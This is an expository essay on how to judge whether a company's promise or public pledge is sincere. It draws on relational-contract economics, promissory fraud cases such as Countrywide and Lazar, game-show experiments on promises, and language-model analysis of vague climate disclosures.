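Economists call a promise of this kind a relational contract. As Halac (2012) puts it, the contract enforces itself if both sides would rather honor it and carry on than break it and end the relationship. The condition is easy to derive. Let *g* be what a company gains, once, by breaking its promise, and let *v* be what the relationship earns it in each later year if it keeps the promise. Let δ be the value today of 1 received next year. It is below 1 because companies are impatient, and because the relationship may end for other reasons. The future business is then worth

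*v*δ + *v*δ² + *v*δ³ + … = *v*δ/(1 − δ)

and the company will keep its promise if *g* is no larger than this.

Suppose breaking the timber pledge would save a maker 10, and the retailer's business is worth 2 a year. If δ is 0.8, future business is worth 2 × 0.8/0.2 = 8, so the maker breaks the pledge. If δ is 0.9, future business is worth 2 × 0.9/0.1 = 18, so the maker keeps it. The maker switches from breaking the pledge to keeping it at a δ of about 0.83. A retailer that knew these numbers wouldn't need to judge anyone's character, because Pryce, with a δ of 0.9, would keep the pledge as reliably as Hallam. A maker that cares only about money and knows its own δ is 0.8 also knows, when it pledges, that it will break the pledge, like the minister who can already see the levees being built.

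The retailer usually doesn't know the numbers. Halac points out that companies are often unsure how much a relationship is worth to the other side. Nor does the prospect of losing the relationship stop an impatient company from pledging in the first place. Farrell and Rabin give the example of two competitors, one of whom proposes that both cut production to push up prices. The proposer would like the other to agree even if it means to cheat, because it will profit for a while and then return to ordinary competition, no worse off than before. Such a proposal is self-committing for a patient company but not self-signalling. Farrell and Rabin add that it would become self-signalling if the punishment left a cheat sufficiently worse off than if it had never made the offer. Losing a contract that it won with a false pledge does not do that to Pryce. (A deliberate penalty might.)

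Customers can punish a broken pledge only if they discover it. If the retailer has an even chance of doing so, the expected loss at a δ of 0.9 falls from 18 to 9, which is less than the 10 the maker saves. Delay has a similar effect. Suppose a maker pledges in 2020, quietly decides to save the 10 at once, and starts losing 2 a year only in 2027, when the retailer finds that the timber isn't certified. In 2020, that loss is worth 2 × 0.9⁷/0.1, or about 9.6, which is also less than the 10 saved. The maker would have kept the pledge if its customers could have checked it every year.

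People can also notice that a target was missed without knowing why. In 2024 Hallam and Pryce both blamed the price of certified wood, just as a B player can let others blame the die.

Customers often learn more from what a company does, when they can see it, than from what it says. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* compared the two in laboratory games and found that, when players had no good reason to believe each other's messages, seeing a partner's action in the previous round helped more. But past conduct predicts future conduct only when the temptations are of a similar size. A maker with a δ of 0.9 and business worth 2 a year will keep every promise that costs it less than 18. If it does so for ten years and the price of certified wood then rises until breaking its pledge would save 30, it will break the pledge despite its perfect record. Customers who trusted that record learned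 that the earlier temptations were below 18, but perhaps nothing about the maker's honesty.

A promise is even less credible when both sides know when the relationship will end. In the last year, the maker has no future business to lose, so it will break the promise for any gain at all. If the retailer can see this coming, it won't trust the maker that year, however well the maker behaved the year before. The maker then has no reason to keep its promise in the year before either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier year, so in theory the promise is never credible. Relationships between companies seldom have a fixed final year, but careers do. Hallam may expect to sell furniture for another century, but if the executive who decides whether to keep the pledge is retiring in a few months with a bonus tied to this year's costs, her δ matters rather than the company's.

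## How do courts prove that a promise was never meant to be kept?

Pryce's retailer would know where it stood if it could read the minutes of the directors' meeting and question the directors under oath. A lawsuit can give it both. The law of promissory fraud lets people who relied on an insincere promise sue the promiser for lying, whether or not they can also sue for breach of contract. In the United States they may win punitive damages, which contract law rarely allows. The retailer would have to show six things:

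1. Pryce made a promise.
2. By promising, Pryce told the retailer that it intended to perform.
3. Pryce had no such intention at the time.
4. Pryce knew it was misstating its intention, or didn't care whether it was, and wanted the retailer to act on the promise.
5. The retailer did act on it, and was justified in doing so.
6. The retailer lost money as a result.

The second step is nearly automatic. Under section 530 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, a statement of intention is fraudulent if the speaker doesn't have that intention. The commentary adds that a promise "necessarily carries with it the implied assertion of an intention to perform", so Pryce need not have mentioned its intentions.

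The third step is the hardest. Lord Bowen's remark that a state of mind is as much a fact as a state of digestion comes from *Edgington v Fitzmaurice*, an 1885 England and Wales Court of Appeal case about a company that invited the public to lend it money. Its prospectus said the loans would pay for building work, horses and vans, and a better supply of fish. The company was in deep financial trouble, and its directors wanted the money to pay its debts. Bowen admitted that it is "very difficult to prove" someone's state of mind at a particular time. But the directors had considered the debts at the board meeting that adopted the prospectus, and their answers under cross-examination revealed their real purpose. They had also put their own money into the company, so they probably expected it to repay the loans, but that did not excuse giving a false account of what the loans were for.

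Some American courts took longer to accept the idea. A 1931 decision in Maine held that breaking a promise could not be fraud, even if the person making it had planned to break it from the start. The American Law Institute's *Institute in the Courts* (2019) describes how Maine abandoned that rule. The manager of a car dealership had signed agreements to buy out his father and stepmother. They then tried to cancel the agreements, and he lost his job. A jury found that the couple had never intended to honor the agreements, and the Maine Supreme Judicial Court upheld the verdict.

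Even when the lie is plain, a claim can fail because the plaintiff was not justified in relying on it. *A Wrong Turn* (2018) criticizes courts that let a fraudster escape by arguing that no reasonable person would have believed the lie. Companies can make this argument about their pledges because so many people regard them as empty. Customers who know that an industry's pledges mean nothing will struggle to show that they were justified in relying on one. Someone who merely approved of a pledge has no claim either, unlike a person who gave money because of it, as Elon Musk says he did when he helped found OpenAI. Legislators can remove these obstacles, as they did in the federal mail fraud statute and in some newer laws on AI companies' safety statements.

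### Why a broken promise proves so little

In 1979 Superscope, a listed company in California, was technically in default on more than $45 million of loans and needed to sell its headquarters for about $16 million. Its president, Joseph Tushinsky, asked a new board member, Michael Tenzer, to look for a buyer. Tenzer found one and asked for a 10 percent fee. According to Tenzer, Tushinsky agreed by telephone, and Tenzer then revealed the buyer's name. The sale went through, but Superscope never paid him.

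California law made Tenzer's unwritten agreement unenforceable as a contract, so Tenzer also sued for fraud. In *Tenzer v. Superscope, Inc*, Judge Grodin (1985) allowed the fraud claim to proceed but said that a claimant needs "something more than nonperformance". Otherwise, anyone could get around the rule about written agreements by calling a broken promise fraud.

Some invented numbers show why this is sensible. Of the 100 furniture makers who pledged to buy certified timber, 70 were sincere. Suppose 40 percent of the sincere makers and 90 percent of the insincere ones eventually break the pledge. Then 28 sincere makers and 27 insincere ones break it. A broken pledge is evidence of insincerity, with a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.4, or 2.25, and it raises the probability that a maker was insincere from 30 to 49 percent. But a court that called every maker who broke the pledge a fraud would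 be wrong slightly more often than right. Ayres and Klass likewise treat nonperformance as relevant but never decisive.

Grodin mentions four circumstances from which courts have inferred fraudulent intent. One is hasty repudiation, which is informative because it leaves little time for an honest change of mind. If 30 percent of the insincere makers and 3 percent of the sincere ones gave up within a year, the likelihood ratio would be 10, and the chance that a maker who quit that early was insincere would be 81 percent. The inference is much weaker if something important changed during the year, such as the price of timber. It also misses patient liars such as Pryce, who waited four years and quit when Hallam did.

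Another sign is that the promisor never tried to perform. This distinguishes Pryce from Hallam, which signed contracts with certified mills, but not from Dunmore, which also did nothing even though its chief executive was sincere. It also doesn't distinguish Pryce from a sincere company that planned to start in 2025. Some effort doesn't prove sincerity either. Ayres and Klass point out that a promisor may take a few small steps to string the other side along and delay a lawsuit.

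Courts also look at assurances that continue after it is clear that the promiser won't perform. These are good evidence of dishonesty but poor evidence of when it began, since a company that gives up in its second year and reassures customers in its third may have been sincere in its first. In an Arkansas case, a bank promised a loan that it knew it could not fund. It hid this from the borrower and kept saying that all was well and that it was only waiting for the signature of a trustee who was temporarily away. Those assurances counted for more because the bank had known from the start that it could not keep its promise.

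Insolvency, the remaining circumstance, matters for the same reason. People who know they cannot pay can hardly intend to. But people in debt often hope they will be able to pay, and some become insolvent only after they promise. Superscope's debts are weak evidence of whether Tushinsky was sincere, since Tenzer's fee was due when the sale closed, and the sale would have brought in ten times the fee.

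The vote on Superscope's board was more revealing. Every outside director voted to allow such fees, and all the insiders, who included members of Tushinsky's family, voted against them. According to *The promise is the lie*, a guide for lawyers (Madnick and Ghoorchian, 2026), Tenzer alleged that Tushinsky knew the directors he controlled would block the fee. If so, he was promising something he had arranged to prevent. But the insiders may have had honest doubts, because the board also discussed whether the company's bylaws permitted such fees. Grodin decided only that Tenzer's claim deserved a trial.

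Several signs together are more persuasive than one. In the California Court of Appeal's *Rambo v. Blain*, a string of broken promises and assurances, along with other circumstantial evidence, was enough to let a claim proceed. But multiplying the signs' likelihood ratios as if they were independent would be a mistake, because they can share a cause. A sincere company that suddenly runs out of money may become insolvent, stop work and repudiate its promise in the same week, all for the same innocent reason. Evidence can also favor the promiser. Ayres and Klass say that a promiser's belief at the time that performing would be in its own interest is strong evidence that it meant to perform.

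### Plans that contradict the promise

The most useful evidence is usually a plan that conflicts with the promise and already existed when the promise was made. *Lazar v. Superior Court* (Werdegar, 1996) concerned a claim by Andrew Lazar, the president of his family's restaurant equipment company in New York. Rykoff-Sexton, a Los Angeles company, spent months recruiting him. Lazar said the company promised that his job would be secure as long as he performed well and that his pay would rise quickly from $130,000 to $150,000. When he asked for a written contract, Rykoff told him that "our word is our bond". He moved his family across the country in 1990 and lost the job two years later.

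Lazar alleged that, while recruiting him, Rykoff was planning a merger of operations that would eliminate his position, and that company policy limited annual raises to 2 or 3 percent. At 3 percent a year, it would take almost five years for $130,000 to become $150,000. An investigator could in principle have found both the plan and the policy in Rykoff's files on the day of the promise, before anyone knew how things would turn out. The court had to assume that the allegations were true and decide only whether they would amount to fraud if proved. It said they would.

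Werdegar contrasted Lazar with Hunter, a welder who resigned after his supervisor falsely told him the company had decided to eliminate his job. Hunter had no fraud claim because his employer could have dismissed him anyway, so the lie left him no worse off. Rykoff, however, had no power to make Lazar leave New York, and presumably could not have persuaded him to move by telling the truth.

Madnick and Ghoorchian say that few promissory fraud complaints in California survive an early challenge, because most rely on bare assertions or on events after the promise. In one case they cite, a borrower didn't use money for the purpose stated when obtaining it, and the court held that this alone did not show what the borrower had intended. The directors in *Edgington* also misstated what they wanted money for, but the judges in that case knew what the board had discussed when it adopted the prospectus.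 Claimants usually have to make their allegations before they can demand documents, so a company's best protection may be that outsiders don't know what to allege.

### Countrywide and the date of the lie

Countrywide, an American mortgage lender, escaped a penalty of $1.27 billion because the government had not proved what Countrywide intended when it signed its contracts to sell home loans to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders. Countrywide promised that the loans would be of investment quality "as of" the date of transfer, which meant roughly that the borrower was likely to repay and the property was adequate security. Fannie and Freddie depended on this promise because they could not examine every loan.

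In 2007, after the market for riskier mortgages collapsed, a Countrywide division began making loans for Fannie and Freddie through a fast new process called the High Speed Swim Lane, or "Hustle". The trial judge, Rakoff (2015), described what the division's managers knew in *United States of America ex rel. Edward O'Donnell v. Countrywide Financial Corporation*. Rebecca Mairone, the division's chief operating officer, dismissed warnings about replacing trained underwriters with entry-level staff. After a pilot, internal reviewers rated 41 percent of the loans high risk, and she pushed to expand the program. The high-risk share then rose above 80 percent. She knew that staff were correcting only 5 percent of the errors before the loans went ahead, yet she made pay depend more on volume and told a colleague, Edward O'Donnell, to remove the quality results from a presentation to executives.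 The government's experts later found that 42.8 percent of the Hustle loans sold to Fannie and Freddie were materially defective.

O'Donnell sued in 2012 and the government joined the case. A jury found Countrywide, Mairone and Bank of America, which had acquired Countrywide, liable for fraud. Rakoff set the penalty at $1.27 billion for the companies and $1 million for Mairone. He wrote that the evidence amply supported the jury's finding of a massive and intentional fraud.

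In *United States ex rel. O'Donnell v. Countrywide Home Loans, Inc.* (2016), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit reversed the judgment without disputing what the managers knew. The court gave the example of a manufacturer that signs a five-year contract to supply widgets of a certain standard and intends to do so. Production later goes wrong, and the manufacturer knowingly ships bad widgets without saying anything about their quality. The court held that this is an intentional breach of contract but not fraud, because a contractual promise is fraudulent only if the promisor, when signing, had no intention of ever performing it. The government had not tried to prove this about Countrywide. The company's contracts were signed before the scheme began, and there was no evidence that the three executives at the center of the case had any part in negotiating them.

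The government argued that Countrywide repeated its claim about quality every time it sold loans, when its executives knew the claim was false. The court disagreed because the contracts used the present tense: Countrywide "warrants and represents" the quality of future loans. The court concluded that Countrywide made its promise once, at signing, and that the words "as of" only set the date by which each loan had to comply. This is a reasonable reading of the grammar, but it gives buyers little protection. Fannie and Freddie were deciding whether to buy loans long after the signing, when the sellers knew that many of the loans were bad.

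Klass (2016), in *The Second Circuit Polices the Contract-Tort Boundary*, sums up the ruling as "No lie, no fraud" and says it follows the usual rules, which he thinks are bad. He would require a company that is breaking a contract to say so, especially if the other side is unlikely to notice the breach soon. The court had mentioned the common law's tolerance for "efficient" breaches, which increase overall wealth. A seller might receive an offer so good that it can compensate its first customer and still make more money. Klass replies that Countrywide created no new value and was simply cheating. The court left open whether silence could be fraud when a company has a duty to speak, because the jury had considered only false or misleading statements.

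Nobody established that Countrywide was sincere when it signed. The case shows how much the law can depend on the date of a statement. Suppose Hallam had secretly abandoned its timber plan in 2022 and announced this in 2024. If it said nothing in between, the reasoning in *Countrywide* would protect it. If it told customers in 2023 that it was on track, they could compare that new statement with what its managers knew that year. Regular progress reports therefore make insincerity easier to prove, although they also give a company that has lost interest a reason to stop reporting.

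### Hidden conditions and the option to pay

Courts currently treat every promise as including a statement that the promiser intends to perform. Ayres and Klass would make this only the default meaning, which the promiser could disclaim or rebut by showing that industry customs or the parties' past dealings had already made it clear that performance was uncertain. But the promiser could never disclaim the narrower statement that they do not intend *not* to perform. A note under the timber pledge reading "we have not decided whether to do this" would protect a company that was truly undecided, but it would not protect Pryce. Ayres and Klass see no value in allowing promises that the promiser intends not to keep. If both sides know that the promiser will never perform, the listener is in effect buying a right to damages, and the two sides could agree on a payment instead.

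Under the default, hiding an important condition, such as a plan to perform only if no better offer arrives, can be fraud, but Ayres and Klass would not make it a crime. They would limit criminal liability to people who intended not to perform, and would require proof "to a moral certainty". Existing law sometimes covers hidden conditions on other grounds. The landlords of the Hawaiian mall kept looking for someone better, and their tenants won damages for emotional distress because of the landlords' reckless conduct. Hawaii's courts later abandoned the rule behind that award, but Klass thinks the landlords' behavior also fits promissory fraud.

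Some promisers intend either to perform or to pay damages. The judge Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a duty to keep a contract is only a prediction that you must pay damages if you don't. If that were all a contract meant, someone who planned to "perform or pay" would be sincere. Ayres and Klass doubt that ordinary people understand promises this way, since listeners want to know whether the thing will happen. They also quote a 1928 letter in which Holmes denied believing that a man promises either to do something or to pay. His theory still influenced the *Countrywide* appeal, where the judges found it persuasive because the contracts required Countrywide to buy back defective loans. Rakoff had answered that offering a refund doesn't make a lie about the product unimportant. The theory does even less to excuse a public pledge like Pryce's, because usually nobody can collect damages when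 a company drops one.

Ayres and Klass also want courts to pay more attention to what the promiser knew. Courts tend to assume that promisers know their own intentions, so any misstatement of intention must be deliberate. But someone who speaks for an organization can be honestly mistaken about what it intends, as Dunmore's chief executive was. Ayres and Klass would require separate evidence that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. They would also create a lesser claim for careless misstatements, which would normally let the listener recover the costs of relying on the promise. Dunmore's retailer could then recover what it had spent because of the pledge without accusing anyone of lying.

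### Intention or probability?

Ayres and Klass go further, arguing that a promiser's intention matters to the listener only as evidence of how likely performance is. They would let a claimant show that a promise was misleading by proving that performance was less likely than the promise suggested. In *The Accidental Promise*, a review of their book, Bagchi (2008) objects that this almost abandons intention, which is central to the everyday moral practice of promising. On this view, the "errors" that Ayres and Klass find in the cases reflect the law's roots in that practice. Bagchi notes that even Ayres and Klass return to actual intention when they define the crime.

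The disagreement matters most for people like Marsili's mechanic, who intends to do a repair he is almost sure will fail. Ayres and Klass would say that he has misrepresented the odds and may be liable for fraud because he knows it. Most of Marsili's readers said the mechanic had lied, though fewer than said so of Coco, so everyday practice does not clearly support Bagchi. Both intention and probability seem to matter to ordinary speakers.

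Bagchi is right that whether a promiser intends to perform is a different question from how likely it is to perform, and a court that merged them could mistake poor odds for dishonesty. A new company with little money and a poor record may sincerely make a promise that it has a 40 percent chance of keeping, even if it should have mentioned the odds. But Ayres and Klass are right that a listener can lose just as much from overstated odds as from a hidden intention, and odds are often easier to prove. Their proposals are most convincing where they keep the two questions separate, allowing a fraud claim against promisers who knew they were misleading people and a lesser claim against those who were careless.

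### Beliefs and boasts

Companies often express a commitment as a belief, such as "we believe we will meet our target". The Supreme Court considered statements of belief in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, told investors before selling shares that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The government later accused it of taking illegal payments from drug makers, and investors sued. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. But a stated opinion is false if the speaker doesn't hold it, and it can mislead if the speaker leaves out important facts about its basis, such as that the company never consulted a lawyer.

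That last point could apply to a company like Dunmore. Suppose it had told investors in a share offering that it believed it would buy only certified timber by 2027. Its chief executive did believe this, but investors might reasonably assume that somebody had worked out the cost. They could base a claim on the missing calculation without proving that anyone was insincere. But the ruling concerned a statute that protects investors in share offerings, so Dunmore's retailer would need another basis for a claim.

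Vaguer language is harder to challenge. *Fraud and Misrepresentation*, a legal reference work, explains that most courts require a false statement of fact and treat "sales talk" or "puffing" as mere opinion. Companies often use this puffery defense when people sue them over climate claims. A furniture maker that says it is "passionate about forests" has probably said nothing that a court would test, and minutes showing that its directors didn't take the slogan seriously might not change that. A retailer that wants to be able to sue would do better to ask for a percentage and a date.

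## Does the wording of a promise show whether it will be kept?

Many people dislike lying, so someone who plans to break a promise may feel more comfortable choosing words that will still be more or less true afterward. A dishonest furniture maker may call itself "passionate about forests" for this reason, as well as because the phrase makes it hard to sue. Sincere promisers don't need such words, because plain ones will also turn out to be true. If enough people behave this way, the wording of a promise will tend to show whether the promiser means to keep it, even though an insincere promiser could easily use plain words too.

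Uyanga Turmunkh, Martijn van den Assem and Dennie van Dolder call such statements malleable. In *Malleable Lies* (2019), they tested the idea on Golden Balls, a British television game show. In the final, two contestants each secretly choose to "split" or "steal" a jackpot. If both split, they get half each. If only one steals, that contestant takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. *Split or Steal?* (van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler, 2012) reports an average jackpot of more than $20,000. Before choosing, the contestants talk freely for a short time, mostly trying to convince each other that they will split.

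The show suits the question well because contestants choose almost immediately after they speak, so outside circumstances have little time to change. Nearly everyone who promises to split and then steals was therefore insincere, though a few may have changed their minds at the last moment.

*Ambiguity in Social Dilemmas* (Turmunkh, 2017) classifies contestants' statements as explicit or implicit, and as conditional or unconditional. An explicit statement says what the contestant will do, while an implicit one only suggests it. "I want to split" is implicit, and a contestant who steals can claim that it was true. A conditional statement, such as "I will split if you split", depends on the other player, so a contestant who steals can claim to have expected the other player to steal. The table shows how many of the 564 contestants split after making each kind of statement.

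| | Unconditional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| **Explicit** | "I will split": 66 percent | "I will split if you split": 59 percent |
| **Implicit** | "I want to split": 58 percent | "I think we should split": 48 percent |

Of the contestants who said none of these things, 32 percent split. Many contestants made several kinds of statement, so Turmunkh also estimated the effect of each kind while holding constant the others, the contestant's age, gender and education, the size of the jackpot and other features of the game. Saying "I will split" was associated with a 22-percentage-point increase in the chance of splitting, and making an unconditional but implicit statement with a 12-point increase. Neither conditional statements nor repeated statements predicted whether a contestant would split.

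Some implicit statements predicted splitting better than the theory suggests. Contestants who said that stealing was not in their nature were 24 percentage points more likely to split, while saying "you can trust me" made no difference. Perhaps the two-way classification misses differences in how easily statements can be explained away. A contestant who steals can explain away a stated wish to split more easily than a claim about their character.

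If half of all contestants split, these figures give "I will split" a likelihood ratio of about 0.5, the same as a timber pledge has when half of the insincere makers refuse to lie. The promise is useful evidence, but even with wording this plain, a third of the people who made it on national television then stole.

### Promises made on request

Pryce pledged because a retailer asked its suppliers to. Governments also ask for pledges, for instance by inviting the leading companies in an industry to sign a list of commitments. Evidence from another game show suggests that requested promises may be less reliable than volunteered ones.

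*Promises and cooperation* (Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven, 2010) studied a Dutch program with a similar final, in which players "share" or "grab". Forty percent of the players volunteered a promise to share, and they were 50 percentage points more likely to share than players who did not. Sometimes the presenter asked a player for a promise, and almost everyone who was asked said yes, but those answers did not predict whether the player would share. A companion paper on the same show, *Can Observers Predict Trustworthiness?* (Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven, 2012), found that 73 percent of players shared after volunteering a promise, 26 percent after giving one on request and 28 percent after giving none. Overall, 43 percent of players shared, so a volunteered promise had a likelihood ratio of roughly 0.3 for grabbing.

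One possible explanation is that people mind lying less when someone has pushed them into it. Ismayilov and Potters (2017), in *Elicited vs. voluntary promises*, point out that the presenter put the question to players who had not volunteered a promise. Those players may already have been planning to grab, in which case the question had no effect on their choice. Only about 20 players made a promise on request, which is too few to show which explanation is right.

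Ismayilov and Potters ran their own test in Amsterdam, using the trust game in which player B can promise to roll a die for player A's benefit. This time A could write first, and 73 percent of A players asked B to promise or to roll. Almost all the B players who were asked made a promise, and half of them kept it, the same rate as for volunteered promises. But A players took the risk of trusting B after 86 percent of the promises they had asked for, compared with 50 to 67 percent of the volunteered ones. Anyone who solicits a pledge may be at risk of trusting it too much for the same reason, although people who ask may simply be more trusting to begin with.

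A much larger experiment found more encouraging results for solicited promises. In *The Effects of Non-Binding Promises on Sequential Cooperation*, Casal, Mittone and Ploner (2026) put 3,003 Americans into chains of five, like firms in a supply chain. Each player could either take a payment and end the game or pass, and everyone did fairly well if all five passed. In some versions, players told the person before them what they would do.

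| | Promised to pass | Kept that promise | Passed overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No messages** | – | – | 61 percent |
| **Had to promise something** | 81 percent | 78 percent | 69 percent |
| **Could promise or stay silent** | 60 percent | 81 percent | 64 percent |
| **Could pay to promise** | 27 percent | 82 percent | 60 percent |

The differences in promise-keeping were too small to be statistically significant. Requiring a promise was also the only arrangement that clearly increased cooperation, apparently because people who would otherwise have said nothing made commitments and then felt bound by them. But governments should probably expect less than 78 percent, because the players were risking only a pound or two, and those who had to promise something could choose "I promise to Take", as 19 percent did. A company replying to a minister could hardly promise to do the opposite of what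 the minister wants.

Soliciting pledges may therefore change what some companies do, even if the signatures are weak evidence of who is sincere. Refusals are more informative. When promises were free and optional, only 39 percent of the players who stayed silent went on to pass, about half the rate of those who promised. A government that wants to learn from the answers should let companies write their own pledges. Charness and Dufwenberg (2008) found in *Broken Promises* that a ready-made promise, which players could only send or withhold, was much less effective at increasing cooperation than messages in their own words. A standard text also makes it impossible to compare how different companies word their pledges.

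People can overlook even good evidence in a promise's wording. Belot and colleagues showed episodes of the Dutch show to 169 people, who estimated each player's chance of sharing. A volunteered promise raised their estimates by about 5 points, when it should have raised them by nearly 50. The viewers could not tell true volunteered promises from false ones. They did better with promises made at the presenter's request, perhaps because the question caught players off guard, but only about five of those promises were true. This advantage may not extend to a company's answer to a government's letter, which the company has weeks to prepare.

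### Measuring vagueness in company reports

Companies leave far more text behind than game-show contestants, and researchers have trained software to read it. Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024), in *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives, corporate emissions*, built a "cheap talk index" with ClimateBERT, a language model that had extra training on about two million paragraphs about climate. The software finds the climate commitments in an annual report and decides whether each is specific, which PRI, a network of investors, explains as numerical and quantifiable. The index is then

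non-specific commitments / all commitments

A report with 20 commitments, 15 of them without figures, scores 0.75. (In game theory even a precise pledge can be cheap talk, so "vagueness index" would be a better name.)

Bingler and colleagues applied the index to 14,584 annual reports from large companies for the years 2010 to 2020. Between 2017 and 2020, companies with higher scores increased their total emissions faster. This link did not appear over the whole period, and even in the later years the statistical model explained only about 7 percent of the variation in how emissions changed. A high score also predicted more bad publicity about the environment the following year.

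Joining a respectable initiative did not make companies more specific. Those that publicly supported a well-known set of recommendations on climate disclosure were, if anything, vaguer than others, and those with externally verified targets were no different. But companies that investors pressed through Climate Action 100+ were more specific, scoring about 4 to 6 percentage points lower on vagueness. That fits the experiments on solicited promises, since an investor who keeps asking one company for details is harder to satisfy with a general pledge.

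None of this shows that companies with vague pledges were insincere, since emissions can also rise when a sincere plan fails. But vagueness may be a more reliable sign of a missing plan than of a lie, and missing plans are the more common problem in organizations. A company that has never worked out how to cut its emissions has no figures of its own to publish, and its pledge is insincere even if nobody lied.

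Dunmore shows how this can fail. It had no plan either, but its staff copied Hallam's press release, including the percentage and date, so the index would rate the two pledges equally. *Discourse vs emissions* (2025), which uses large language models to compare what companies say about climate with what they emit, notes that Bingler and colleagues did not look for this kind of imitation or for inconsistencies within a company's story. *Detecting Greenwashing Hints in ESG Reports* (2025) observes that researchers often analyze style but seldom check whether a report backs up its own claims, and that automated fact-checking still struggles with such complicated material. Checking for support looks like the better approach, because a consistent account of how to reach a target is harder to produce than a copied target.

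### Listening for lies in earnings calls

Other researchers have tried to detect corporate deception itself. Larcker and Zakolyukina (2012), in *Detecting Deceptive Discussions in Conference Calls*, collected transcripts from 2003 to 2007 of the quarterly phone calls in which executives of listed companies discuss their results with investors. They labeled a call deceptive if the company later had to correct that quarter's accounts in a way that suggested serious trouble. The strictest of their four definitions of serious trouble required the American securities regulator to have charged the company or its executives with fraud or material misstatement. They then counted words in 19 categories.

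Executives on deceptive calls appealed more often to general knowledge, with phrases such as "everybody knows", and spoke less about shareholder value. Deceptive chief executives also used more extremely positive words and fewer anxious ones. Larcker and Zakolyukina measured how often the model scored a randomly chosen deceptive call higher than a randomly chosen truthful one. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The model was right 57 to 63 percent of the time for chief executives and 58 to 67 percent for finance chiefs, doing best under the strictest definition. It performed at least as well as models based on the companies' accounts.

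Wording is still a poor basis for accusing anyone. Under the strictest definition, 1.7 percent of finance chiefs' calls were deceptive. When the model flagged roughly the most suspicious tenth of calls, it caught 27 percent of the deceptive ones and wrongly flagged 10 percent of the truthful ones. Because truthful calls were far more common, about 95 of every 100 flagged calls were truthful. The model classified 89 percent of calls correctly, compared with 98 percent for simply assuming that every call was truthful.

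A flag had a likelihood ratio of about 2.8, slightly more than the 2.25 for a broken pledge in the example of the 100 makers. Flags would probably work less well on timber pledges, but if they worked equally well, one would raise the probability that a maker is insincere from 30 to 55 percent. Larcker and Zakolyukina studied what executives said about past results, not what they promised to do. They also chose telephone calls because formal filings are scripted, change little from year to year and pass through many hands, and a public pledge has much more in common with a filing. They warn that careful rehearsal would make deception very hard to detect even on the calls.

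### When promisers know the test

Sincere promisers also have good reasons to hedge. Suppose 30 percent of promisers are insincere, and 80 percent of the insincere ones hedge, compared with 40 percent of the sincere ones. Hedging then has a likelihood ratio of 2 and raises the probability of insincerity from 30 to 46 percent. Now suppose a few lawsuits frighten the sincere promisers, and their lawyers persuade 70 percent of them to hedge. The ratio falls to 1.14, and hedging raises the probability only to 33 percent. Harsher penalties for broken promises can therefore make wording less informative. The same problem affects anyone interpreting the hedged language in AI companies' safety frameworks.

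A reader who distrusts every condition would also penalize the candor that Ayres and Klass want to encourage. If Hallam had written "unless the price of certified timber doubles", its pledge would have been conditional and more honest. The reader should look at who can decide afterward whether the condition has been met. Anyone can look up a timber price, but only Hallam can say whether buying certified wood was "commercially practicable", so that phrase is malleable in the same way as "I want to split".

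The game-show findings also may not apply to organizations, because a contestant knows their own plan, chooses their own words and personally feels the discomfort of lying. In a company, the person who writes the pledge may know nothing about the plan. Even when the same people write the promise and decide whether to keep it, they seem to feel less discomfort about lying when they act together, judging by the broken promises of the two-person teams that Nielsen and colleagues studied.

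Finally, companies adjust the wording of their disclosures to suit the algorithms that read them, according to research cited by Bingler and colleagues, who chose a language model over a list of keywords partly for that reason. But even with a better model, Pryce could still add a number and a date, and if retailers started to reward precision, sincere and insincere makers would soon be hard to tell apart by their wording again.

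Precise wording is therefore almost no evidence of a company's sincerity, and Pryce's pledge was as precise as Hallam's. Vague wording is weak evidence against it, mostly because it suggests that nobody has made a plan. It is stronger evidence if someone has asked the company for a figure, a date and a condition that outsiders can check, and the company has declined without giving a good reason. If the company agrees, the retailer has learned little about its intentions but knows what to look for in the company's purchasing contracts.

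## What does an organization do after a promise it means to keep?

Hallam's purchasing contracts are evidence of sincerity because people who intend to do something usually start arranging to do it. The philosopher Michael Bratman built a theory of intention on this idea in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). For Bratman, an intention is more than a strong wish. A man in Leeds may wish both to spend June with his sister in Lisbon and to save money, without doing anything about either. Once he intends to go, he treats the question as settled. He has to work out how to get there, so he looks at flights. He stops considering anything that would rule out the trip, such as a course that runs all June. If the airline cancels his flight, he looks for another.

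In January, he can intend to go without having chosen a flight. Bratman holds that intentions are usually partial plans, which people fill in as the time approaches. But if he reaches the end of May without having thought about flights, and this doesn't trouble him, he probably never intended to go.

Hallam likewise had to find mills and money after its pledge, and could not sign a ten-year contract with an uncertified mill, whereas Pryce could sign any contract it liked. Outsiders can't observe a company's deliberations, but they can look for the results during the first year.

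| Sign | At a furniture maker that means its pledge | A cheap imitation |
|---|---|---|
| **Budget** | The financial plan includes the extra cost of certified wood | A "forest fund" made up of existing spending |
| **Person in charge** | A named manager can refuse a timber contract | A head of sustainability with no authority |
| **Interim dates** | A fifth of the timber is certified by the end of next year | A first deadline after the present managers retire |
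| **Internal rules** | Buyers may not sign uncertified contracts that run past 2027 | A policy that buyers can ignore |
| **Executive pay** | The purchasing chief loses a large bonus if the company falls behind | A bonus too small to matter |

These signs mean little if the buyers carry on as before, which would be decoupling. Even a sincere company may be slow to start, but it has little reason to keep working on something its promise rules out. Plans that conflict with the promise therefore matter here, as they do in court.

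### Asking people about their plans

Psychologists have tested a similar idea on individuals. According to *A Goal‐Activation Framework of True and False Intentions*, a true intention comes with a commitment that activates a goal, and active goals influence how people plan and think about the future. A false intention lacks that commitment, so the goal should stay inactive. If this is right, people who mean what they say should be able to tell an interviewer more about their planning.

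Because liars can prepare, *The Effect of Question Expectedness and Experience on Lying about Intentions* (2012) distinguishes questions they expect from those they don't. Most people expect an interviewer to ask for basic facts about a trip, and liars may rehearse those answers so well that they give more detail than honest travelers. The paper predicts that liars will give less detail than honest travelers when the questions are unexpected. Sooniste (2013), in *True and False Intentions*, describes one of the first tests of whether such strategic interviewing can expose a false intention.

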